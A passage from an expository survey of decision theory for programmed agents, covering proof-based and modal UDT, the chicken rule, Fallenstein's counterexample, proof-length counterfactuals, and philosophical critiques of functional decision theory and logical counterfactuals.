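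1. If PA proves A ≠ a for some action a, return a.
2. For each action a, find a utility u such that PA proves "A = a implies U = u". If some action has no such u, give up.
3. Return the action with the highest u.

In Newcomb's problem, PA proves the correct conditional for each of the two actions from the code of world(). If PA is sound, the chicken rule again excludes any others, so the agent takes one box.

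Slepnev originally wrote that PA would be inconsistent if it proved a second utility for an action, and corrected this to "unsound" after a reader objected. If an ordinary program returns 1, PA proves that it does, so a proof of A ≠ 1 would make PA inconsistent. But this agent's output depends on the oracle's answers, which PA may be unable to establish, so PA could prove the false statement A ≠ 1 and still be consistent. Similarly, if PA is consistent, adding the false axiom "PA is inconsistent" gives a theory that is consistent but unsound.

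PA can't prove that this agent takes one box. If it did, it would also prove that the agent doesn't take both, and the agent would then take both. We can prove that the agent takes one box in a stronger theory that proves PA is sound.

The oracle removes the arbitrary limit on proof length that Slepnev disliked. It also gives "optimal" a definite meaning, because the agent returns whichever action PA proves to be best, if there is one. A reader doubted that an oracle could answer questions about programs that call the oracle. Slepnev replied that the agent uses the oracle only to check whether certain proof searches would end. The Newcomb argument in PA seems to need only the assumption that the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question.

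But no real computer can act as a halting oracle. The agent also gives up whenever PA can't prove an exact utility for some action, and asymmetric games remain as hard for it as they were for Slepnev's earlier algorithm. *Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT* (2012) adds that the third step requires the agent to tell which of two utilities is higher. It can do this for whole numbers and fractions, but the algorithm doesn't work for real numbers in general.

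A bounded agent can still play chicken. Nesov proposed the rule before anyone added an oracle. Suppose the agent first searches for proofs of A ≠ a up to length n, then for proofs of consequences up to a shorter length m. If an honest and a misleading conditional about the same action both have proofs within length m, combining them gives a proof of A ≠ a that is a little longer than 2m. If n is large enough to include that proof, the agent finds it in its first search and takes a. Because the agent is an ordinary program, PA then also proves A = a, which makes PA inconsistent. So if PA is consistent, the agent finds no misleading conditional about an action for which it can find an honest one.

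This guarantee requires a non-misleading proof that fits within m, so the agent still has the earlier problems of choosing a limit and searching blindly up to it.

Another objection to the rule, from Benson-Tilsen's *UDT with Known Search Order* (2014), is that the agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge. It is also unclear whether an agent that could rewrite its own code would keep the rule.

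### Uncertainty and exploration

Real agents run on hardware that can fail, so they are never certain what they will do. *Embedded Agency* argues that this uncertainty often doesn't solve the problem. An agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still go through the usual argument within that 95%. As the cosmic-ray example shows, a small chance of acting differently doesn't make conditional probabilities sensible.

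Epsilon-exploration goes further by having the agent actually take every action with some small probability ε, so it eventually gets evidence about actions it would normally avoid. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* treats this as the counterpart of the chicken rule for agents that reason with probabilities. Exploration works only if the agent can't predict when it will explore. One way to ensure this, similar to the chicken rule, is to have the agent take a different action whenever it is too sure which one it will take.

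A bounded agent can explore if it faces similar choices often enough to learn from them and can tolerate an occasional bad action. However, it learns only what happens when it takes an action unpredictably. In *Embedded Agency*'s example, an exploring agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. The interviewer may not predict a theft that happens only as a rare experiment, and may see no point in punishing it. The agent could conclude from this that stealing is worthwhile, but if it stole as a policy, the interviewer would see that and not hire it.

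Copies of the agent raise the same difficulty. In a discussion of *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, Slepnev pointed out that randomness gives the intended result only if all the copies randomise together, which isn't realistic in the Prisoner's Dilemma. For example, suppose an agent that normally takes one box in Newcomb's problem experiments with taking both, while the copy inside the predictor doesn't experiment. The agent gets $1,001,000, which suggests that it should take both boxes every time.

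A probabilistic agent could immediately take any action to which it assigns probability 0, but Benson-Tilsen notes that in one proposed framework this may raise the probability only to an infinitesimal amount.

### Agents that know their search order

Benson-Tilsen also works out which search orders lead to the five-and-ten failure. PA can get from "there is a proof" to "the agent finds that proof" only with information about the order in which the agent searches. This step can't always be available, because the same argument would then also prove that the agent takes the $10, and PA would be inconsistent.

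The agents in this model have a halting oracle but no chicken rule. For each action, an agent goes through a list of possible utilities in a fixed order and records the first one that PA proves the action yields. It then takes the action with the highest recorded utility.

For each action, the agent always records either the true utility or the first utility on the list. If PA proves a wrong utility for an action, it also proves the right one, and together these imply that the agent doesn't take the action. PA then proves every statement of the form "if the agent takes this action, the utility is u", so the agent stops at the first utility on the list and records it.

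For the five-and-ten problem with possible utilities 0, 5 and 10, and with ties going to the $10, the theorem gives these results:

| First utility tested for the $5 | First utility tested for the $10 | The agent takes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or 10 | 0 | $5 |
| 0 | 0 | $10 |
| Any | 5 or 10 | $10 |

The first row shows the familiar failure. Suppose PA proves that the agent takes the $5. Then PA also proves every conditional about taking the $10, so the agent records 0 for the $10. It records 5 or 10 for the $5, so it takes the $5. PA can prove this whole implication, so by Löb's theorem it proves that the agent takes the $5.

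When both lists start with 0, the agent takes the right bill for a bad reason. If PA proves that the agent takes the $10, the agent records 0 for the $5 and at least 0 for the $10. It then takes the $10, using the tie rule if the two values are equal. By Löb's theorem, again, PA does prove that the agent takes the $10.

An agent that knows only the possible actions and utilities can guarantee the best result only by starting every list with the highest possible utility. Suppose it does this, and PA proves that it doesn't take a particular action. The agent then records the highest utility for that action, and takes an action for which it has recorded that utility. If PA is sound, the action it takes yields the recorded utility, which is the highest possible. If PA proves no such thing about any action, none of the agent's records is misleading.

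Starting from the top therefore has the same effect as the chicken rule, and Benson-Tilsen summarises the result as "playing chicken with the universe is the only way to win". The theorem covers agents that record the first utility they find for each action, so it doesn't apply to Slepnev's original agent. Benson-Tilsen calls the result "some small evidence" that agents which know every logical consequence of their beliefs may have to limit what they know about themselves.

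### Searching from the best outcome down

Modal UDT uses the same idea but runs a single search over all outcomes and actions:

```
for each outcome, from best to worst:
    for each action:
        if PA proves "this action leads to this outcome":
            return this action
return a default action
```

In the five-and-ten problem, the agent first looks for an action that PA proves will yield 10. If PA proved that taking the $5 yields 10, the agent would take the $5 and get only 5. PA would then have proved something false, which is impossible because PA is sound. PA does prove that taking the $10 yields 10, so the agent takes the $10.

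As written, the agent needs an oracle for what PA proves. The name "modal" comes from provability logic, in which □ is a symbol with its own rules. *From halting oracles to modal logic* (2015) shows how to use these rules to calculate what such an agent does. Suppose action 1 yields 10 and action 2 yields 5, and the agent tests action 1 first. Write p for "the agent takes action 1".

1. From the world program, the utility is 10 exactly when p is true.
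2. From the agent program, p is true exactly when PA proves "if p, then the utility is 10".
3. Substituting the first into the second gives p ↔ □(p → p).
4. PA proves p → p, so p is true, and the agent takes action 1.

In harder problems, p may remain on both sides. If every p on the right is inside a □, a theorem of provability logic gives an equivalent formula that doesn't contain p. The post argues that a program can find this formula and work out whether it is true. An ordinary computer can therefore determine what the oracle agent would do, but only when both the agent and the world can be written as formulas of this kind, which isn't possible for most worlds a bounded agent might face.

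Modal UDT has no explicit chicken rule, but something similar appears if the agent tests action 2 first. Since action 2 yields 5, "if the agent takes action 2, then the utility is 10" is true only if the agent doesn't take action 2. The agent takes action 2 if PA proves that conditional, so it takes action 2 exactly when PA proves that it doesn't. This is r ↔ □¬r, where r means "the agent takes action 2".

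The order of the tests still affects what PA can prove. When the agent tests action 1 first, PA proves that it takes action 1, and so proves every claim about what action 2 would yield. This doesn't harm the choice, since the agent has already found the best outcome. *Third-person counterfactuals* explains that an explicit chicken rule would prevent these proofs. Without one, we can't always use the agent's own conditionals to say what an untaken action would have yielded.

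More generally, modal UDT chooses the best action on any problem that provability logic can express and PA can prove to be fair in Slepnev's sense, if we add a strong enough consistency axiom to PA. How strong the axiom must be depends on the problem. No single version of modal UDT succeeds on all of these problems, because for any given version we can write a fair problem in which the action it takes leads to a worse outcome than any other.

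### When the outcome depends on what is provable

Fallenstein found a two-action decision problem in which modal UDT makes the worse choice. Action 2 always yields 5. Action 1 yields 0 if PA proves that the agent doesn't take it, and 10 otherwise.

Action 1 looks clearly better. An agent that takes action 1 without any reasoning gets 10, because PA, if sound, can't prove that the agent doesn't take action 1. But modal UDT with PA takes action 2. To show this, let C be the statement "if the agent takes action 1, then PA proves that the agent doesn't".

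1. Suppose PA proves C. Action 1 yields 0 when PA proves that the agent doesn't take it, so PA also proves "action 1 yields 0".
2. Suppose the agent takes action 1 anyway. It looks for a way to get 10, then 5, then 0. PA proves directly from the world program that action 2 yields 5, so the search can't get past 5. The agent must therefore have found a proof that action 1 yields 10, or a proof that it yields 5.
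3. Either proof conflicts with "action 1 yields 0". PA can combine the two, and so it proves that the agent doesn't take action 1.
4. Steps 2 and 3 show that if PA proves C, then C is true. PA can carry out this argument, so by Löb's theorem it proves C, and with it "action 1 yields 0".

If the agent took action 1, C would give PA a proof that the agent doesn't take action 1, which is impossible if PA is sound. The agent therefore takes action 2 and gets 5.

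Models of PA show where the reasoning goes wrong. PA doesn't prove that the agent avoids action 1. If it did, it would also prove "if the agent takes action 1, it gets 10", and the agent would act on that at the start of its search. By the completeness theorem, PA therefore has models in which the agent takes action 1. The agent in effect uses these models as its possible worlds, since PA proves "if the agent takes action 1, it gets 0" exactly when the agent gets 0 in all of them.

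The models of PA in which the agent takes action 1 don't include the ordinary natural numbers, because the agent actually takes action 2. In each of these models, the statement "PA proves that the agent doesn't take action 1" is true, although no such proof exists. An agent playing chicken takes action 1 when this statement is true, and this world gives utility 0 when it is true. The agent correctly works out what happens in these models, but they are poor guides to what would happen if it took action 1.

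Nesov had hoped that the chicken rule would solve a long-standing problem about counterfactuals, because it forces a theory to describe the consequences of every action consistently. He soon decided that this was less interesting than he had thought. Replacing the agent with an equivalent program that the theory can't analyse gives similar descriptions, but it requires first finding every place where the world depends on the agent, which was the original problem.

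One defence of modal UDT is that Fallenstein's problem isn't fair in the technical sense, because the payoff depends on what PA can prove about the agent as well as on what the agent does, and every agent fails on some problem. Fallenstein's answer is that this failure gives no warning. In a problem that rewards action 1 if PA is consistent and action 2 otherwise, PA can't prove what either action yields, so the agent clearly lacks the information it needs. In Fallenstein's problem, PA proves exactly one outcome for each action, which is what the agent was supposed to need, but the outcome it proves for action 1 is wrong.

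A stronger theory would avoid this particular problem, but we can then rewrite the problem so that the payoff depends on what the stronger theory proves. If we dismissed such problems as unfair, we would also exclude problems in which predictors reward an agent according to what they can prove about it. The Troll Bridge problem raises a similar difficulty for agents that reason with probabilities.

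## Competing accounts of logical counterfactuals

Fallenstein's problem shows that an account of logical counterfactuals has to do more than pick out provable conditionals. It should give sensible consequences for actions the agent doesn't take, so that taking the $10 would still be worth $10 to an agent that takes the $5. When we suppose the agent's program gives a different output, copies and predictions of the agent should change too, but unrelated facts should stay the same. The account should also include a method for working out these consequences from the text of the programs.

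People can apparently reason this way in some cases. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, give the example of P = NP, a mathematical claim that implies many apparently hard problems are easy for computers. If it were true, the encryption that protects the internet would fail. This inference would still seem right after someone had proved the claim false. But in ordinary logic everything follows from a falsehood, so logic alone gives no reason to prefer this consequence to any other.

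### Intervening on a graph

Pearl's causal interventions use a graph in which arrows run from causes to effects. To intervene on an action, we set its value, remove the arrows leading into it, and follow the arrows leading out to find its effects. In a Prisoner's Dilemma between identical programs, no arrow connects the two players' actions, so intervening on one does not change the other.

Soares and Fallenstein consider adding a node for the algorithm A() that both players run, with an arrow to each player's action. The agent then cooperates, because setting this node to "cooperate" makes both players cooperate, for a payoff of 2, while setting it to "defect" makes both defect, for a payoff of 1.

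Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory intervenes on a node of this kind. So does its successor, functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, propose as a rival to causal and evidential decision theory. The philosopher Alexander Kocurek gives a formula for it. In the notation of Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* (2024), slightly simplified, the value of an action a is

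FDT(a) = Σ P(s ‖ the agent's algorithm selects a) × V(a, s).

Here s ranges over states of the world, V(a, s) is the utility of doing a in state s, and P(s ‖ X) is the probability that s would hold if X were true. Causal decision theory uses the same formula, but X is "the agent does a". In Newcomb's problem with a 99% accurate predictor, a different output from the algorithm would probably have led to a different prediction. FDT therefore calculates the same expected payoffs as evidential decision theory and takes one box.

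Evidential decision theory and functional decision theory (FDT) disagree about a case called Smoking Lesion. Some people are born with a brain lesion that causes cancer and also makes them smoke, while smoking itself is harmless. An evidential agent that enjoys smoking doesn't smoke, because smoking would be evidence of the lesion. An FDT agent smokes, because the output of its algorithm makes no difference to whether it was born with the lesion. FDT lets a prediction of the agent's choice vary with that choice but holds the lesion fixed, provided that the graph it uses correctly shows what depends on the algorithm's output.

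Soares and Fallenstein doubt that anyone knows how to draw logical graphs. Drawing even a causal graph requires treating a large collection of transistors as a single action. Drawing a logical graph also requires separating algorithms from the physical processes that carry them out, and recognising the agent's algorithm when someone has rewritten it in another programming language or disguised it.

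Finding exact copies of A() would not be enough either. Suppose the opponent takes the same action as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite action otherwise. Cooperating is worth 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6, and defecting is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4, so the agent should cooperate. To get these numbers, the graph needs an arrow to the opponent's action from A() and another from a source of randomness, and a search for copies would find neither arrow.

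It is also unclear how a change to one algorithm should affect others. If A() returned something else, a program that calls A() would obviously be affected, but it is harder to say whether a rival who relies on a rough model of the agent and never refers to A() would be. Soares and Fallenstein point out that a general answer would make the graph unnecessary. The environment is itself an algorithm that contains the agent, so we could ask directly how its output changes when A() changes. This led them to the proof-based version of UDT, which searches for such consequences without first locating the agent.

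### Objections to functional decision theory

Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who works on decision theory, refereed the FDT paper for a journal and later published his criticisms. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), has three worries about supposing that a mathematical function has a different output:

- When mathematicians suppose something impossible, such as a largest prime, they accept whatever follows from it, including contradictions. If FDT's suppositions work like this, then if the algorithm selected both boxes, the opaque box would be empty, and it would also contain a million dollars and a round square.
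- An agent that makes the supposition presumably stays certain of basic arithmetic. But basic arithmetic implies that the supposition is false. The agent's probabilities would then violate the rule that whatever follows from a certainty is also certain.
- "The algorithm selects a in this problem" is not about a particular place and time. It is unclear whether the algorithm's outputs in other problems should stay the same. If they change, FDT may recommend an act because of the benefits of a different act in a different problem.

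The supposition can also change events from before the agent existed. In Schwarz's Procreation case, an agent knows that having children would make its life miserable, and has reason to believe that its father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, there is a significant chance that the agent would never have existed. The agent prefers a miserable life to no life, so FDT recommends having children.

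A commenter replied that the case is inconsistent if every generation reasons in exactly the same way, because it would require infinitely many ancestors. Schwarz answered that he meant that the father's choice probably matches the agent's, not that it certainly does. With that correction, the case is consistent, and an FDT agent has a worse life in it than an agent who follows causal decision theory.

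The philosopher William MacAskill objects to FDT's conclusions as well as to its missing details. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill, 2019) presents the Bomb case, in which an agent must choose between two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. A predictor simulated the agent, predicted that it would take Right, and therefore put the bomb in Left. She errs only once in a trillion trillion cases. FDT recommends Left, because if the agent's algorithm selected Left, the predictor would almost certainly not have put a bomb there.

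Abram Demski replied that the agent should judge a policy by the probabilities that define the problem. By that standard, a policy of taking Left carries a 1 in 10²⁴ chance of burning to death, while a policy of taking Right costs $100 nearly every time. Taking Left is better unless burning to death is worse than losing $10²⁶. This reply won't persuade anyone who thinks MacAskill's agent should take Right simply because it already sees the bomb.

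Another commenter noticed that the case doesn't specify what the simulated agent sees. If the simulated agent sees no bomb, the agent can take Left when it sees no bomb and Right when it sees one. UDT then gives the answer MacAskill wants.

Bomb is mainly an objection to choosing by the prior, but MacAskill's other objections concern logical dependence itself. In one, Scots tend to take one box, the English tend to take both, and a predictor looks only at nationality. The predictor does better than chance without running anything like the agent's algorithm, so FDT would presumably ignore the correlation and take both boxes. Demski suggested accepting this result. MacAskill replied that FDT would then lose much of its motivation, because the case for taking one box never seemed to depend on how the predictor works.

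Demski's answer seems better. An English agent that decided to take one box would still be English and still find the box empty. But if a predictor runs the agent's code, the same decision would have changed the prediction.

MacAskill also imagines a series of cases in which a simple physical cause of the prediction gradually comes to resemble a reasoning predictor. At some point FDT must switch from taking both boxes to taking one, although the cause has hardly changed. A small change can reasonably switch the best action. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, if the opponent matches the agent with probability m, cooperating is worth 2m and defecting is worth 3 − 2m, so the best action switches at m = 0.75. But FDT lacks a way to measure how much a crude predictor depends on the agent's algorithm.

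There may not even be a fact about whether two machines run the same algorithm. MacAskill describes an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one doesn't. The machines compute different functions if the minus sign means "negative" in both countries, but they compute the same function in different notation if it means "positive" abroad.

This ambiguity does little harm to someone who has both programs as text. Whatever we call the two algorithms, we can prove that one displays the other's result with the sign reversed, so we can work out either result from the other. The ambiguity matters when the agent has to identify programs in physical processes. MacAskill notes that on most accounts of computation, a physical process runs many algorithms at once. If part of the US economy happened to match the agent's algorithm, a different output would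 change the economy too.

Demski acknowledged that these problems are real but argued that other theories share them. Evidential decision theory, for example, has serious trouble with agents that are computer programs and can prove too much about their own actions. He added that FDT was meant as an umbrella term and was left partly vague by design. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) nevertheless repeats the charge that the theory is too underspecified to give real recommendations. Some defenders now leave logical counterfactuals out of the theory and don't try to define in general when two algorithms are the same.

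### Short proofs and long proofs

Scott Garrabrant proposed a test that needs no graph. In Newcomb's problem, one can show from a few lines of code that taking both boxes yields $1,000. To prove that taking both boxes yields ten billion dollars, one would first have to prove that the agent doesn't take both, which may take much longer. Garrabrant conjectured that if "X implies Y" has a much shorter proof than "X implies not Y", then Y is a real counterfactual consequence of X.

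He left "much shorter" and "real consequence" informal, and offered the test as a sufficient condition, not a definition. The conjecture gives no verdict when both proofs are about equally long. Even so, *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* shows that it sometimes gives the wrong verdict. The example consists of an agent program A() and a world program U():

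```
def A():
    found = PA proves "A() == 1 implies U() == 10"
    return 1 if found else 2

def U():
    if A() == 2: return 5
    return 10 if PA is consistent else 0
```

Action 2 always yields 5. PA is consistent, so we would expect action 1 to yield 10. But PA proves that action 1 yields 0:

1. Suppose A() returns 1. Its search must have succeeded, so PA proves "A() == 1 implies U() == 10".
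2. PA can check that proof and follow the agent's code, so PA also proves that A() returns 1.
3. PA can combine these two results, so it proves that U() returns 10.
4. According to the code of U(), it returns 10 only if PA is consistent. PA therefore proves its own consistency.
5. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA can do this only if it is inconsistent. So PA is inconsistent.
6. U() therefore returns 0.

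PA can carry out this whole argument, including the proof of Gödel's theorem, so it proves "A() == 1 implies U() == 0".

Since PA can't prove its own consistency, it has a model in which "PA is inconsistent" is true. In that model the agent's search succeeds, the agent takes action 1, and U() returns 0. So "A() == 1 implies U() is not 0" has no proof at all, and the conjecture implies that action 1 would really yield 0. By the same reasoning, it implies that PA would be inconsistent if the agent took action 1. In fact, the agent finds no proof that action 1 yields 10, takes action 2, and gets 5.

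Accepting the verdict, and saying that the agent controls whether PA is consistent, seems hard to defend. If we replace A() with a program that simply returns 1, this doesn't change whether PA is consistent, and U() returns 10.

The mistake comes from step 1, where the success of the proof search is inferred from the action. The search determines the action, so this inference goes backwards from effect to cause. It is valid in logic, but in a causal graph, intervening on the action would cut the arrow from the search to it. The post concludes that nobody yet has a good logical counterpart to this cut.

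The failure can occur even when both proofs exist. Suppose A() only searches for proofs up to length n. PA can prove that action 1 yields 10, because a full trace of the agent's search shows that it takes action 2, and any claim about what action 1 yields then follows. But any such proof must be longer than n, or the agent would have found it and taken action 1. The proof that action 1 yields 0 only has to mention n, so its length grows roughly with the number of digits in n. Raising the limit from a million to a trillion makes this misleading proof at most about twice as long, while any proof of the intended result must be longer than a trillion.

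*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* tries to fix the idea by adding what we know to the premises, even if this makes them inconsistent. In the example, the premises would include both "PA is consistent" and "A() returns 1". From these and the code of U(), it takes only a few lines to prove that U() returns 10. A proof that it returns 0 has to use Gödel's theorem, so it is longer. Each statement receives a value that is close to 1 if its proof is much shorter than the proof of its negation.

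This gets the example right, but an update to the post reports that the revised conjecture also has a counterexample. The values are also less informative when the premises obviously contradict each other, because every statement then has a fairly short proof. A mathematician might reason sensibly about what would follow if Fermat's Last Theorem were false, since its proof is very long. But mathematicians also reasoned mostly sensibly about sets before Bertrand Russell found a short contradiction in their assumptions, and the values don't capture this.

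*Counterfactual Induction* generalises the idea of a probability distribution to build proof length into a version of logical induction, so that questions about impossible worlds have definite answers. This helps meet the demand for a method, but the answers can still be wrong.

### Doing without impossible worlds

Jessica Taylor thinks the search for logical counterfactuals is a mistake, because any sufficiently detailed story about an impossible world contains a contradiction. In her example, a robot learns that its source code is K, takes action X, and later confirms by running K that K returns X. If the robot still believes that it could have taken action Y, it seems to believe in a world where K returns Y, which is impossible.

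One of Taylor's alternatives is counterfactual nonrealism, which holds that there is no fact about what would have happened if the robot had taken Y. Before it acts, the robot doesn't know which action it will take, so it can compare material conditionals about X and Y. Proof-based UDT works in much the same way. Once the robot knows that it took X, every conditional about Y is trivially true and no longer useful.

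On this view, whether an action was open to an agent depends on how much the observer can prove, so one agent may be unable to judge another's choice. In an example from Soares and Fallenstein, the actions High, Med and Low yield 3, 2 and 1, and an agent's code is "return Low". Suppose we ask proof-based UDT which action would be best for this agent. PA can prove that the agent doesn't take Med, and therefore that if it takes Med, it gets 3. If the procedure tests Med before High, it wrongly recommends Med.

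Nonrealism also does not solve the problem of spurious counterfactuals. An agent that updates on what it sees before comparing conditionals refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging.

Taylor came to prefer another alternative, policy-dependent source code. One program can't produce two policies. So if the robot had a policy of taking Y on seeing K, its code would be some program other than K, and the robot would have seen that program instead. The world in which it has this policy is unusual but not contradictory.

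This requires giving up the usual assumption that what an agent sees depends only on its earlier actions. The code the robot sees depends on its whole policy, including what it would do later. That suits updateless decision theory, which already evaluates whole policies. Taylor also thinks this approach removes the need to play chicken. A spurious proof starts by showing that K returns X, but an agent considering Y no longer assumes that its code is K.

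Schwarz and Kocurek make a similar suggestion in philosophical terms. Schwarz asks why FDT doesn't simply suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses a", an ordinary claim that could have been true. Kocurek notes that "the agent's algorithm" can mean either the particular function the agent actually uses, whose outputs are mathematical facts, or whatever function the agent uses in the world under consideration, which may be different. On the second reading, FDT needs no impossible supposition, and Kocurek thinks it still gives its intended answers in the standard cases.

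According to Kocurek, given some modest assumptions, the two readings coincide only if the agent is certain that it would be using the same function no matter what that function selected. People rarely have this certainty because they rarely know their own algorithm, but Kocurek allows that an artificial agent with access to its source code might. Under Taylor's proposal, even that agent would lack the certainty, because reading the code is another observation that could have been different.

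The main difficulty is deciding what the world would be like if the code were different. If the robot's code had been different, its programmers would have written something else, so something earlier must have been different as well. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between left, which always pays $10, and right, which always pays $5, and has learned to go left. The most likely world in which it still goes right on the next turn may be very unlike ours. Perhaps going right pays $100 there. The agent might then go right in our world because it judges that choice by its counterpart's payoff in the other one.

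This could happen repeatedly. Some possible versions of the agent might have a built-in exception: "after N turns, go right if you have gone right at most 1/N of the time". If a tenth of these versions are in worlds with very high payoffs, one of them might look attractive by about N = 10. The agent would then never learn to go left more than about 90% of the time. The critic who raised this possibility called it a loose sketch, since the proposal doesn't include a full decision procedure.

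Taylor replied that if an agent goes right when left is plainly better, it is easier to believe that the agent has a different goal, or isn't an optimiser, than that perfect optimisation led it to go right. But a more believable supposition can still be a worse guide to action, and the critic remained unconvinced.

Another commenter suggested a smaller change, in which the agent supposes that its code is K′, which matches K except that it returns Y in this one situation. Taylor accepted this as a version of her idea. The timing of the change still matters. If K becomes K′ before the predictor in Newcomb's problem reads the code, the prediction changes too and the agent takes one box, but if the change comes afterwards, the prediction stays the same and the agent takes both. Taylor also conceded that adding a special case to the code might be punished in problems like Troll Bridge.

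### Conditionals with impossible antecedents

Philosophers call an "if it were" sentence a "counterpossible" when its "if" part is impossible. On one common view, the vacuity thesis, all such sentences are true, as they are on Stalnaker's account. The thesis is useless for an agent that knows its own code, because it implies that every action the agent won't take would bring every possible reward.

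The thesis also seems to conflict with how people use these sentences. In *Counterpossibles in Science*, McCloone, Grützner and Stuart (2022) report an experiment on people's judgements of counterpossibles, propose a semantics to fit those judgements, and defend it against supporters of the thesis.

A common alternative adds impossible worlds, in which the laws of logic or mathematics may fail. We then look for the nearest world where the "if" part holds, even if that world is impossible. A false sum can be true in an impossible world without making every other statement true, because what is true in that world needn't include all its logical consequences.

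MacAskill doubts that appealing to the nearest impossible world would help FDT. Yudkowsky and Soares use the example of supposing that 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. MacAskill says that physics depends on mathematics, so when he tries to imagine a world where this sum fails, he imagines one without atoms, electrons, or anything of value. A defender can reply that impossible worlds needn't be so unlike ours, but then needs a measure of nearness that keeps atoms, changes the prediction, and leaves the lesion unchanged. Choosing that measure requires already knowing which facts depend on the agent's output.

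Kocurek surveys two other approaches. One puts mathematical facts into a causal model as nodes, which amounts to drawing the logical graph again. The other treats an impossible supposition as a change in what words mean. When we ask what would follow if "not" obeyed different rules, we are considering a different interpretation of "not", which we can reason about without contradiction.

Kocurek uses this idea to answer Schwarz's worry about probabilities. Suppose an agent imagines that a sentence and its negation are both true, and gives each probability 1. This seems to break the rule that the two probabilities must add up to 1. But the agent's "not" may differ from the one we use to state the rule. In our sense of "not", "the sentence is not true" has probability 0, so the rule still holds and the expected utility formula can use these probabilities.

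This shows that the numbers can be coherent, but not what they should be. Pearl and others have methods for discovering causal links from data, and Kocurek acknowledges that no similar methods exist for logical dependence. He suggests that artificial agents might learn which graphs or measures of nearness earn them the most utility in typical cases. These agents would get no direct evidence about policies they never follow, which is the usual problem with exploration.

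Even causal decision theory may need impossible worlds. On the standard account of counterfactuals, if the laws of nature are deterministic, they would have been different had you acted differently. According to *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* (2021), this makes the theory recommend denying Newtonian physics no matter how confident you are that it is true. One of the paper's two proposed repairs is to add impossible worlds. This supports Demski's point that FDT is not the only theory with the problem.

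Recent attempts to supply a theory of logical counterfactuals are tentative. *Contaminated Worlds Theory* suggests that FDT may need such a limited range of impossible suppositions that Gödel's and Turing's results won't be an obstacle, but describes this idea as speculative.

### Is the material conditional enough?

The economist Giacomo Bonanno argues in *The material conditional is sufficient to model deliberation* (2020) that none of this formal apparatus is necessary. He describes a possible world by its environment, the action taken, and the outcome. A function gives the outcome for each combination of action and environment. The agent believes a conditional if it is true in every world the agent considers possible.

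In his example, Bob wants a hot shower in an Italian hotel. The right tap is labelled "c" for "caldo", or "hot", but Bob thinks it means "cold". He considers two worlds possible. In one, he turns the left tap and gets hot water, and in the other, he turns the right tap and gets cold water. "If I turn the left tap, I get hot water" is true in both worlds, so Bob believes it. "If I turn the left tap, I get cold water" is false in the world where he turns the left tap, so he doesn't believe it. His conditionals are therefore not trivial, even though his beliefs about the plumbing are wrong.

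Bonanno avoids trivial conditionals by assuming that a deliberating agent considers every available action possible, on the grounds that nobody can deliberate about a choice they already know they will make. Nesov's agent also has to be ignorant of its own action, but Nesov had to explain how a program that can read its own code stays ignorant.

After choosing, Bob knows that he will turn the left tap, and every material conditional with "I turn the right tap" as its antecedent becomes true. Bonanno therefore treats "if I were to turn the right tap, I would get cold water" as a restatement of what Bob believed before he chose. This would also let Taylor's robot make counterfactual statements about the action it didn't take, but only as reports of its earlier beliefs.

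Bonanno also requires the agent to have the same beliefs about the environment whichever action it considers, which excludes the cases that motivate UDT. The agent cannot believe "if I take both boxes, the opaque box will be empty, and if I take one, it will contain $1,000,000" or "if I cooperate, my copy will cooperate", so it takes both boxes and defects against its copy.

Bonanno defends the assumption with a version of a case by the philosopher Andy Egan. Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like to, as long as he isn't one himself, and after careful thought he is sure he isn't. A friend tells him about a study in which every psychopath was sure of not being one, but only a fraction q of the other people were. If a fraction p of people are psychopaths, the probability that Paul is one, given his certainty, is

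p / (p + (1 − p)q).

With p = 1% and q = 10%, this is about 9%, which might be enough for Paul to decide not to press. The friend then adds that every psychopath in the study pressed a fake button, while some of the others didn't. Paul's decision not to press is now evidence that he isn't a psychopath, so he should press after all. Bonanno concludes that people shouldn't treat their own beliefs or choices as evidence while they are deliberating.

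The example is a good reason not to treat a choice as a symptom. But that is compatible with FDT, since Paul's algorithm doesn't affect whether he is a psychopath, just as a smoker's algorithm doesn't affect whether the smoker has a lesion. Bonanno's assumption also excludes dependence on a copy or a simulation, and the example doesn't support that exclusion.

Bonanno's formal framework can even recommend taking one box if we define the environment in Newcomb's problem as whether the predictor is right, which has probability 0.99, instead of as what the opaque box contains. The agent's beliefs about the environment are then the same for both actions, as Bonanno requires.

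| | Predictor is right | Predictor is wrong | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $990,000 |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $11,000 |

Bonanno would reject this table, because the function from actions and environments to outcomes is meant to describe causes. But the conditional gives no reason to prefer either description. The material conditional may well be enough for deliberation once someone has decided which facts stay fixed, but UDT still needs a way to decide this.

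### What each account needs from utility

The accounts also differ in what they can use as a definition of utility.

| Account | What the definition of utility has to provide |
|---|---|
| Intervention on a graph | A value for each action and state |
| Proof length | The text of a fixed definition |
| Counterfactual nonrealism | A fixed definition whose dependence on the action the agent can prove |
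| Policy-dependent source code | Values for worlds where the agent has different code |
| Bonanno's conditionals | A value for each outcome |
| Impossible worlds | Values for worlds that may contain contradictions |

A constant program such as the Newcomb world program already meets the requirements of the proof-length and nonrealist accounts. To use it with a graph or with Bonanno's conditionals, someone first has to separate the action, the other facts, and the result, which means finding every place where the program depends on the agent.

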